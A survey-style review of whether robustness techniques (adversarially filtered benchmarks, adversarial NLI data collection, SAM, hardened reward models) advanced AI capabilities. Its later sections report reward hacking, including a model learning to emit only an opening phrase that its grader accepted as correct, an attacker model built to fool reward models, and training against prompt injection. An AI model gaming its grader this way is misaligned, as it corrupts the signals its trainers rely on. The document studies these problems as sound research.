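An earlier form of filtering produced *SWAG* (2018), a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question offers one real ending and three written by a language model. In a sample question from *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019), a woman sits at a piano on stage, and the right answer is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. In one of the wrong answers, she is in the crowd, watching the dancers. The filter combined four simple models that used only features of style, such as an ending's length and its most common words. It repeatedly replaced endings that these models could identify as machine-written, until the models' accuracy fell from 60% to near the 25% expected by chance.

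BERT appeared two months later and nearly matched human accuracy on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (2019) therefore repeated the procedure, using a stronger language model to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them.

| Benchmark | Best model at release | People | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (2018) | 59.2% | 88.0% | 86.3% (BERT, 2018) |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 47.3% | 95.6% | 85.2% (RoBERTa, 2019), 95.3% (GPT-4, 2023) |
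| WinoGrande (2019) | 79.1% | 94.0% | 91.2% (UNICORN, 2021), 87.5% (GPT-4, 2023) |

UNICORN was trained on WinoGrande's training set, while GPT-4 was given only a few examples in its prompt, so the later scores in the last row measure different things. By the mid-2020s, all three benchmarks were too easy to separate the best models.

High scores did not settle whether the models had learned common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) argues that commonsense reasoning had made little progress despite UNICORN's score of 91.2%. It also notes that AFLite often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, so many of the questions left in WinoGrande are not true Winograd schemas. A model can answer a lone sentence correctly by using a clue that would mislead it on the other sentence in the pair. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrased WinoGrande's validation questions, and every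 model tested did worse on the paraphrases.

### Training on filtered data

Filtering a dataset removes some misleading clues but also makes the dataset smaller. To separate the two effects, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately on all of SNLI, on 182,000 examples that AFLite kept, and on 182,000 chosen at random. They tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, as in "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The table covers only pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis, grouped by what the two sentences share.

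| Training data | Same words | Same run of words | Same clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI (550,000) | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random selection (182,000) | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered by AFLite (182,000) | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered data gave better results than training on three times as much unfiltered data, and it took less computation. However, the test may overstate the benefit of filtering. The hypothesis does not follow from the premise in any of these pairs, so a model that predicts this answer more often will score higher. AFLite also increased the share of neutral pairs in SNLI, which could have taught RoBERTa to predict it more often. On seven other groups of difficult inference questions, training on the filtered data changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +2.1 points relative to training on all of SNLI.

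In other experiments, discarding data lowered accuracy more than careful selection raised it. An EfficientNet-B7 trained on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept correctly classified 10.4% of the hard photographs in ImageNet-A, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the whole dataset. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa reached 74.7% after training on about 10,000 unfiltered questions, but did no better than chance after training on the 9,248 filtered ones. AFLite had removed the patterns that were easiest for RoBERTa to learn, and too few examples remained for it to learn anything else.

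Training on WinoGrande improved models' results on related tests, but little of the improvement can be credited to its filter, AFLite, because Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the full training set of 40,938 questions, including those AFLite had rejected. Accuracy on the original Winograd schemas rose to 90.1%, compared with 83.1% after training on an earlier set of 1,886 similar problems. On COPA, which asks about causes and effects, training on WinoGrande before the usual fine-tuning raised accuracy from 86.4% to 90.6%. The first gain could come entirely from having more than 20 times as much training data, and Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that the tests might share WinoGrande's clues.

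### The three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Adversarial data collection has a more direct link to robustness research. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trace the idea partly to "Build it Break it Fix it", a computer security contest in which some teams write programs and others attack them. Emily Dinan, one of the researchers, had already used a version of the approach to make offensive-language detectors harder to fool.

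For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a crowd worker received a short passage and a label and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand fighting, unlike ranged weapons. The worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged fighting, and the model classified this as true. Workers had five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the label of every example the model had misclassified.

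Workers tried to fool BERT in the first round, a group of RoBERTa models trained on the first round's examples in the second, and RoBERTa models also trained on the second round's examples in the third. The share of attempts that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second. It was 8.6% in the third, which added news, fiction and other new kinds of text. The average time to produce a successful example was about 200 seconds in the first round, 355 in the second and 284 in the third. The 162,865 training examples also include attempts that failed to fool the model, while the test sets contain only successful ones.

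Nie and colleagues reported record results on two standard tests. On MNLI, their RoBERTa scored 91.0% in familiar genres and 90.7% in new ones, compared with the 90.2% that RoBERTa's developers had reported for both. But Nie and colleagues' model scored 90.8% and 90.6% when trained on SNLI and MNLI alone. Adversarial data therefore added at most 0.2 points, and the rest of the gain came from additional non-adversarial data and differences in training. BERT's score in familiar genres fell from 86.7% to 85.6% after three rounds of adversarial examples.

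A fairer comparison replaced part of the ordinary data with ANLI, keeping the number of examples constant. This changed accuracy on SNLI and MNLI by at most half a percentage point in either direction, but raised accuracy on the first round of ANLI from 48.0% to 73.3%. Adding ANLI to the training data also raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and workers had used numbers to fool the model in more than a third of the first round's examples. Adversarial data corrected particular weaknesses, but those weaknesses were too rare in the standard tests to affect the scores.

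### Two controlled studies of adversarial collection

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether adversarially collected data improves a model more widely. They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. All workers used the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay, and those writing against a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it.

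The researchers then built matched training sets of about 11,300 questions. For example, if three of a passage's five questions had fooled BERT, they put those three in one set, three randomly chosen questions from the adversarial workers in a second, and three ordinary questions in a third. The table averages the share of exactly correct answers over 12 outside datasets, which range from biomedical research to trivia. Its last column uses questions that other researchers had collected to fool RoBERTa. The "original" data are 23,100 existing questions about Wikipedia.

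| Training questions | BERT, outside datasets | RoBERTa, outside datasets | RoBERTa, adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 23.4% | 38.0% | 21.9% |
| Random, from adversarial workers | 30.2% | 42.6% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary | 33.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Original only | 20.2% | 46.6% | 15.7% |
| Original and fooled BERT | 29.3% | 42.2% | 25.2% |
| Original and random adversarial | 33.6% | 47.0% | 24.6% |
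| Original and ordinary | 35.4% | 47.7% | 16.1% |

Training on adversarial questions improved a model's performance on other adversarial questions but worsened it on most other data. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT made RoBERTa's training set 50% larger but lowered its average score on the outside datasets by more than four points. Mixing in original data nearly closed the gap between ordinary questions and randomly chosen adversarial ones, but not the gap between ordinary questions and those that had fooled the model.

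This probably happened because workers looked for whatever the model did badly and avoided what it did well. In the validation sets, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. The questions that fooled BERT also needed arithmetic more often. This narrower mix helped on DROP, a numerical reasoning test that was also built adversarially. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on it after training on random adversarial questions and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones.

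In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round of adversarial data collection was too few. They collected hypotheses about ten passages from old books for 20 rounds by three methods: with no model, with a fixed RoBERTa, and with a RoBERTa retrained after every round. Each method produced 11,000 hypotheses before checking. The final test was nearly 1,000 hypotheses that researchers wrote about the same passages without any model.

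Ordinary data gave the most accurate model for the first four rounds. It then stopped helping, while adversarial data continued to improve the model. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa scored 84.4% with the retrained opponent's data, making 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged it better value because more ordinary data no longer improved the model. The benefit carried over to a newer model, ALBERT, which scored 85.8% with the retrained opponent's data and 83.1% with ordinary data.

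Both studies found that a small amount of adversarial data is worse than the same amount of ordinary data. Their data differed in how thoroughly it covered the test. Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage, all written against one unchanging model, and tested on other datasets. Wallace and colleagues ended with about 700 hypotheses per passage and tested on the same passages. A worker who finds a trick that fools a fixed model can keep using it, but a retrained model learns the trick, so the worker has to find another. Many rounds of this produce data with broad coverage. Consistent with this, the data collected against the retrained model had more varied wording and longer sentences.

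Retraining cannot be the whole explanation, because data collected against the fixed opponent also beat ordinary data after 20 rounds. The amount of data per passage evidently matters too. When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on HANS and MNLI, which use other passages, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy. This is consistent with what Kaushik and colleagues found on outside tests. Adversarial collection can improve a model within the area the data covers, but nobody has run 20 rounds on a dataset broad enough to show a general gain.

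### Hard benchmarks as a guide for research

Some researchers intended the second route to capability from the start. *Dynabench* (2021) presents a web platform where people try to fool current models, and hypothesizes that testing models and collecting data this way will make progress even faster. Its successor paper, *Dynatask* (2022), describes benchmarking as a cycle meant to push progress further, in which a new test replaces each one that models master.

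There is good evidence that developers paid attention to filtered benchmarks such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which became standard in reports on new language models. Developers also used them to choose training data. When Hugging Face built FineWeb, an open dataset of web text for pretraining, in 2024, its researchers trained small models on different versions of the text and compared their scores on a handful of tests, including both benchmarks. They favored the versions that produced better scores.

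It is much harder to show that the filtering accelerated progress. BERT was designed for language understanding in general, and it overcame SWAG within two months of the dataset's release. Later gains on HellaSwag came mainly from larger models and more text, which also raised scores on unfiltered tests. FineWeb used several unfiltered tests too, and its choices might have been the same without HellaSwag. A harder test can reveal a difference between two methods that an easier one hides, but no study has measured how much research this redirected.

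Filtering against one model may also make a benchmark specific to that model's faults. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three models and tested BERT and RoBERTa on each version. The weakest filter used ESIM, a pre-transformer network.

| Tested | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
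| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's lead over BERT is 1.3 points on the original data, 9.6 points when BERT is the filter, and 5.6 points when RoBERTa is. The gap between two models thus depends heavily on which one the researchers used as the filter. But part of the difficulty is common to all models, since filtering with even the old ESIM network removed enough easy examples to lower RoBERTa's score by nearly 14 points.

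RoBERTa was more accurate than XLNet on MNLI, by 91.0% to 89.6%, but XLNet led by 48.3% to 44.4% on the third round of ANLI, which workers had written to fool RoBERTa. Nie and colleagues had tried to limit this problem by using several RoBERTa models with different random seeds, and they suggested that future rounds could mix architectures.

A filter of this kind also selects questions whose official answers are wrong. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong official answer, and it gets 90% of the other 970 right. It fails 97 of those, and any correct answer it gives to the 30 faulty questions is also marked wrong. A benchmark made of its apparent failures would then have up to 127 questions, nearly a quarter of them faulty, compared with 3% of the original set. The drop in human accuracy in the table, from 88.1% to 77.8%, may partly reflect such errors and partly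 the removal of easy examples.

The same problem affects recent benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Questions that leading models could answer were rejected, and human experts then reviewed the rest. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

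### Choosing reinforcement learning problems by pass rate

In 2025, difficulty became a common criterion for choosing training problems for reasoning models. These models learn partly by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, each attempt $i$ receives a weight

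$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over the attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has a weight of 1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every $r_i$ equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all eight attempts right in 66% of cases. At a pass rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are wasted in this way.

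DAPO, which Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, discards training problems that the model always or never solves and draws new ones until the batch is full. With four other changes already in place, this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. The gain is large, but the competition has only 30 problems, and replacing the discarded training problems requires additional attempts that the baseline did not get. Companies disclose little about how they select training problems, though Moonshot AI reported in January 2025 that it trained Kimi k1.5 more often on problems the model tended to fail.

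Selection by pass rate resembles AFLite, since both measure how often a model succeeds and remove what is too easy. But selection by pass rate also removes what is too hard, so it usually drops problems with wrong official answers, whereas AFLite tends to keep such examples. It also has a different purpose, which is to save computation by concentrating on problems from which the model can currently learn. It has closer precedents outside robustness research. In the 1990s, researchers on face detection used hard-example mining, retraining their systems on pictures that had caused false alarms. In active learning, from the same decade, people label the examples about which a classifier is least certain. Curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2009, orders examples from easy to hard.

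### Model-written examples and self-play

Language models can now write the difficult examples themselves, using methods from both adversarial training and instruction tuning. Cohen and colleagues train on the hardest of GPT-5.2's rewrites, which is adversarial training with rewrites in place of small perturbations. Evol-Instruct, a 2023 instruction-tuning method from Microsoft and Peking University, uses a language model to make requests more complicated, without checking whether they fool any particular model.

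Alisa Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on AFLite, published the WANLI dataset in 2022. They selected MNLI examples on which a model's predictions kept changing during training, much as active learning selects uncertain cases. GPT-3 then wrote new examples with similar patterns, and people corrected them. Training on WANLI instead of MNLI, which is four times as large, raised accuracy by 11 points on HANS and 9 points on ANLI. Both are tests of robustness, so these gains do not show that a model became better at ordinary inference.

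In self-play, one model sets problems and another, often a copy of it, tries to solve them. This looks like the contest between attacker and defender in adversarial training, but the setter has a different goal. A true adversary would do best with a problem that nobody can solve. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, the setter's reward is one minus the solver's pass rate, but it falls to zero if the solver never succeeds. R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues (August 2025), rewards the setter most when the solver's answers are split evenly:

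$$\text{reward}=1-2\,\big|\hat p-\tfrac12\big|$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer. Both rewards encourage problems at the edge of the solver's ability, which is the aim of a curriculum. Their direct predecessor is a 2017 method by Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who had one agent set tasks for another, which they called an automatic curriculum.

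R-Zero, which trains without any human-written problems, raised the average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by 6.5 points on mathematics tests. That figure compares the model before and after training, so it does not show that self-play is better than spending the same computation on ordinary problems. The method has no official answers and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The share of these answers that were right fell from 79% to 63% as the problems became harder over three rounds.

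## Use of these techniques in training frontier models

Most of the experiments described so far used models that are small by current standards. It is harder to tell whether the same techniques have improved the largest models, because the evidence depends on what their developers publish. Developers who release their models' weights publish the most detailed accounts of training.

### What developers report

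The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training the base model in three stages: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code; midtraining on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text and practice problems; and a short stage that extends the model to long documents. Post-training then uses example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Watts and colleagues describe AdamW with cosine annealing, which lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve, as the standard recipe for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Meta's Llama 3. That recipe does not include SAM's perturbation of the weights.

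DeepSeek trained the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. It used Muon, a newer optimizer, for most of the weights and AdamW for the rest. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't mention adversarial examples, SAM or embedding noise in its account of pretraining. DeepSeek filtered its web text to remove machine-generated and templated pages, rather than examples that are easy for a simple model.

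Both developers worked hard to keep training stable. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous OLMo generation, covers stability as one of its main topics, because sudden jumps in the loss waste computation and can harm the final model. DeepSeek traced such jumps to extreme values in layers where each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. It prevented the jumps partly by limiting certain internal values to between −10 and 10. Stability work makes training more reliable, but it is unrelated to resisting attacks or corrupted inputs.

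The table lists the closest relatives of robustness techniques that developers have described for these and other well-known open models.

| Model | Closest technique | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | Problems filtered by difficulty; adversarial prompts for teaching refusals | Post-training |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) | Weights rounded to 4 bits during training; a grader that improves during training | Post-training |
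| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | About 4,000 problems, as hard as the model could still learn from | Reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | Problems of moderate difficulty; a model that writes attacks for safety training | Post-training |
| Magistral (Mistral, 2025) | 38,000 mathematics problems of suitable difficulty, chosen from 501,000 | Reinforcement learning |
| Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | More than half of the example answers discarded as too easy; medium and hard problems | Post-training |
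| Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | Reward models combined by averaging their weights | Reinforcement learning |
| DINOv3 (Meta, 2025) | Random blur, colour changes and rescaled position coordinates | Pretraining |

None of these techniques computes an attack on pixels, embeddings or weights to raise general accuracy. The most common, choosing problems by difficulty, has its closest precedents outside robustness research. DINOv3's blur and colour changes overlap with corruption augmentation, but researchers in self-supervised learning adopted them to stop networks from matching two crops of a picture by superficial clues such as colour. *DINOv3* (2025) credits its results to larger models and datasets, careful data preparation, and a method that keeps detailed features from deteriorating during long training.

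Adversarially filtered data appear more clearly in evaluation, where both developers tested their models on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. DeepSeek's largest new base model scored 88.0% on HellaSwag, only 1.6 points above its predecessor, and 81.5% on WinoGrande, a gain of 2.6 points. It gained 26.9 points on a test of factual knowledge.

Developers choose what to describe, so leaving a technique out of a report is weak evidence that they did not use it. They also publish some reports late or not at all. Meta announced Llama 4 without a full technical report, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, lists the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as forthcoming. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long documents on how they test their strongest models, but say little about optimizers or training data. Any of them could use SAM without outsiders knowing.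 The drawbacks and likely benefits of these techniques are a better guide than published reports to whether a developer would want them.

### Overfitting in pretraining

Language models train on most of their pretraining data about once, so there is little overfitting for a regularizer to reduce. Ettinger and colleagues trained the smaller OLMo 3 model for one pass over their collection of 5.93 trillion tokens and stopped the larger one at 5.5 trillion. The collection repeats some of its best documents, but most of each batch is new to the model. The loss on a new batch, measured before the update, is effectively a test loss, because the model cannot have memorized text it hasn't trained on.

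The remaining errors come mainly from limited model size, limited data and the unpredictability of text. Adversarial training makes the training task harder without adding new text. It could still help the model learn better features, as ALUM seemed to do for BERT, but the benefit would have to exceed the gain from spending the same computation on more data.

Pretraining could become more vulnerable to overfitting if developers run out of good text. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied models trained repeatedly on a fixed set of only 200 million tokens. The best setting for weight decay, a form of regularization, was about 30 times the usual value. They did not test whether adding adversarial perturbations to well-tuned weight decay would improve the models further.

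### The break-even point for SAM

A scaling law can estimate how much an adversarial method would have to improve pretraining to pay for itself. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one in 2022 while developing Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters:

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $L$ is the predicted loss on new text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two are the penalties for finite size and finite data. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the prediction is

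$$1.69+0.0835+0.1632=1.9367$$

SAM computes two gradients per update, so the same compute budget covers only 700 billion tokens. This raises the data term to 0.1981 and the total loss to 1.9716, an increase of 0.035. To match ordinary training with the same budget, SAM would have to lower the loss by 0.035 relative to ordinary training on 700 billion tokens. That reduction is about 12% of the loss above the 1.69 floor.

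Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 after finding that the original constants did not match the published data well. Their version has a higher floor, 1.82, and a data term of $2085.4/D^{0.366}$. The next table applies both versions to three methods, using the relative compute requirements calculated earlier, with the model fixed at 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Cost per token | Affordable tokens | Loss to win back, 2022 constants | Loss to win back, 2024 constants |
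|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 2 | 700 billion | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| One-step embedding attack, as in ALUM | 2.33 | 600 billion | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Five-step attack with clean data, as in AdvProp | 7 | 200 billion | 0.118 | 0.078 |

A developer could reduce the penalty for SAM by shrinking the model as well. With about 50 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the penalty falls from 0.035 to 0.027 under the 2022 constants. The penalty is also smaller for a model with more training data, because each additional token matters less. At OLMo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens, the penalty for halving the data would be 0.024 under the older constants and 0.013 under the newer ones. These figures are extrapolated from smaller experiments, so they are rough estimates.

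The available evidence suggests that SAM doesn't reach even the lower targets. In Watts and colleagues' small models, SAM's pretraining loss was no better than AdamW's, even though SAM used twice the computation. SAM might still help much larger models, but a developer would need a reason to expect a benefit before running the test.

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the first version of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost \$2.75 million, at \$2 per hour for each graphics processor. The initial pretraining ran for 9.5 days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024, and cost about \$1.95 million. Using SAM throughout pretraining would roughly double that. Midtraining took about 1.5 days on 1,024 processors and cost \$74,000 including evaluations, so using SAM only there would add less than 3% to the total.

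Using SAM only late in training is therefore much more realistic. In the OLMo-2-1B experiment, this added only about 1% to the computation and reduced forgetting, but it did not improve the base model. A developer who compares only base models would therefore have no reason to adopt it.

DeepSeek dealt more directly with a problem SAM might solve, the damage from storing weights with fewer bits. During post-training, it rounded many of the weights to 4 bits before each calculation but applied the updates to a full-precision copy, so the model learned weights that still worked after rounding. Because the developer knows in advance how rounding will change the weights, this method needs no adversary or second gradient. Watts and colleagues rounded their models' weights only after training, so it is unclear whether SAM would still help a model trained DeepSeek's way.

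### Adversarial training of reward models

Reinforcement learning offers robustness techniques a more promising use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_\ell$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_\ell)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

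where $R$ is the score. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. At first the answers usually improve, but with enough training the model exploits the reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. A harder-to-fool reward model could therefore allow more useful training.

To test this, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a second language model to find the mistakes first. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

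1. Take the reward model to be hardened, $R_1$, and another reward model, $R_2$.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train an attacker that writes answers which $R_1$ scores highly and $R_2$ scores poorly.
3. Keep the answers on which the two disagree unusually strongly.
4. Pair each with an ordinary answer that $R_1$ scored above average, and label the ordinary answer as better.
5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
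6. Attack the new model and repeat. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

The attacker's own reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T(x)\\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to the prompt, and $C$ is chosen to make the second case worse than the first. The weight $\lambda$ was around 10. If $R_1$ gives an answer 1 and $R_2$ gives it −2, the attacker's reward is 21. If $R_1$ gives an answer 2 and $R_2$ gives it 1, the reward is −8, even though $R_1$ scores this answer higher. This pushes the attacker towards answers that $R_1$ overrates and $R_2$ scores very low. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two reward models equally, the success rate under their strict test fell from 92.9% to 16.4%.

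Step 4 saves human labour but assumes that strong disagreement means a bad answer. A synthetic experiment tested this assumption, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Disagreement correlated strongly with lower quality among the attacker's answers (−0.70), but hardly at all among ordinary answers (−0.05). The method can still miss a bad answer that both reward models score too highly.

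The attacks worked on leading reward models of the time. People judged 50 answer pairs for each of three models and confirmed that the attack had succeeded in 79% to 100% of them. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation.

### Longer training and better answers

Hardening the reward model allowed reinforcement learning to run longer before quality declined. With real human comparisons, the language model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic experiment, however, peak quality rose only slightly. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the later decline, and a developer who noticed it in time could have stopped the ordinary run near its peak.

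Stopping in time is harder in practice because nobody can measure true quality at every step. In the experiment with real comparisons, Bukharin and colleagues measured quality with other models, including a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. That model had confirmed only 24% of the attacks on one reward model, while people confirmed 83%, so it could miss some of the reward hacking it was supposed to detect.

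Adversarial training barely changed the reward model's standard accuracy. Its score on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy on difficult conversations rose from 61.2% to 64.0%, but accuracy on ordinary conversations fell from 97.2% to 96.1%. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the language model worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

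The full Adv-RM procedure took 672 processor-hours, compared with 224 for the conventional one. Running the conventional method for longer would not have matched its results, since the answers were already getting worse, but the extra money could have paid for more human comparisons or a larger reward model. The researchers also tested a cheaper alternative that adds answers taken from unrelated prompts. It performed well, but training was less stable than with Adv-RM, so deliberately searching for mistakes seems to have helped.

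### Graders for reasoning models

For mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid reward models by checking the final answer or running tests. DeepSeek did this for its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, partly because it had found that learned reward models could be exploited in long training runs. But many tasks, such as writing an essay or a proof, have no simple check.

Language models used as graders can also accept responses that contain no answer. In July 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues reported a training run that collapsed when the model being trained learned to write only a short opening phrase, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, which the grader accepted as correct. They added 20,000 such openings, labelled as wrong, to a grader's training data, and it then almost never accepted them. This is adversarial training in a loose sense, since the examples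 came from a known weakness and not from an attack on each new version of the grader.

DeepSeek-V4 uses the same network to produce answers and to grade them. For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek wrote scoring guidelines and used reinforcement learning to train the network both to answer and to apply the guidelines. DeepSeek says this gives highly robust scores with few human labels, but it does not report how often the grader can be fooled. Because the same network does both, it could also accept the errors it makes when answering.

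The best example of a link between stronger graders and capability is DeepSeekMath-V2, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues published in November 2025. One model wrote proofs and another looked for errors in them. As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, so the researchers used more computation to check difficult proofs and trained the checker further on the results. A third model checked whether the reported errors were real. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a demanding mathematics contest for undergraduates. That score also depended on a strong base model and a lot of computation at test time, so it is not a measure of how much the improved checker contributed.

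Google's Gemma 3 used a safeguard that takes less compute, based on a 2024 method by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues. They trained several reward models separately and averaged their weights into a single model, whose scores were less sensitive to mislabelled comparisons and unfamiliar answers. Google did not publish a version of Gemma 3 without this step, so its effect on the finished model is unknown.

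### Refusals and prompt injection

Frontier developers use adversarial training for security, to make models refuse harmful requests or ignore prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document. In 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all described training models to resist such hidden instructions. Google reported no significant loss of performance on ordinary tasks for Gemini, but none of the three claimed a general improvement. In 2024, however, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues adversarially trained a model with 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, and it scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.3 for Zephyr, a similar model without this training. Other differences in training may explain part of that gap. Training against the later embedding attacks by Xhonneux and colleagues largely avoided such losses, which suggests that good methods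 can limit them. There is little sign that training models to resist these attacks makes them more capable at anything else.

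## How much capability progress robustness research caused

A technique can raise accuracy in a controlled experiment and still contribute nothing to the progress of AI, because developers may ignore it or have other ways to get the same gain. Anyone who claims that robustness research caused some of that progress has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the research. The claim needs four things to be true:

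1. The technique came from robustness research.
2. Its gain survives a compute-matched comparison.
3. Nothing else would soon have supplied the same gain.
4. The technique, or something built on it, persisted in later systems.

The third and fourth conditions concern time. If a field improves by $r$ points a month and a technique adds $g$ points, the technique brings later results forward by about

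$$\Delta t\approx\frac{g}{r}$$

A gain of 0.5 points in a field that improves by 0.1 points a month equals about five months of progress. If a rival method with the same gain appears two months later, and the two gains do not add together, the first technique gave the field that gain only two months sooner. After that, the field is no further ahead than it would have been without the technique.

### The four tests applied

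| Technique | From robustness research? | Gain at equal computation? | No early substitute? | Persisted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp | Yes | Not shown; near zero for Fast AdvProp | No: better training recipes gained more | No |
| Embedding perturbation | Yes | Yes for ALUM on BERT; untested for FreeLB | Doubtful: larger models and more text gained far more | Not in published pretraining recipes |
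| SAM | Partly: it came from work on generalization | Yes for image classifiers; no for ordinary language-model pretraining | Partly: stronger augmentation supplied much of the gain | In some image models |
| Robust transfer | Yes | Untested | No: self-supervised networks gained about as much | No |
| AugMix | Yes | Untested for clean accuracy | No: AutoAugment gave the same clean gain | Rarely |
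| Adversarial data | Partly: also from work on dataset bias | With equal numbers of examples, only on similar questions | Doubtful: hard-example mining is older | Yes, mainly as benchmarks |
| Hardened reward models | Yes | Partly: longer ordinary training made answers worse | Unclear: mathematics and code often need no reward model | Probably, in related forms |

No technique clearly passes all four tests. Hardened reward models come closest, since developers still need graders that a model can't easily fool, but the evidence for them is recent and comes from few experiments. SAM has the best evidence of a gain at equal computation. Small amounts of adversarially collected data reached general-purpose models. For example, Google's 2021 FLAN project included Adversarial NLI among its 62 instruction-tuning datasets, but nobody has measured what that dataset contributed.

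### AdvProp and the ImageNet record

AdvProp is the easiest case to place in time, because researchers tracked the best ImageNet accuracy among networks trained only on ImageNet.

| Date | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | EfficientNet-B7 | 84.3% |
| September 2019 | EfficientNet-B7 with RandAugment | 85.0% |
| November 2019 | EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp | 85.5% |
| February 2020 | EfficientNet-B8 with MaxUp | 85.8% |
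| February 2021 | NFNet-F6 with SAM | 86.5% |
| June 2021 | VOLO, a vision transformer | 87.1% |

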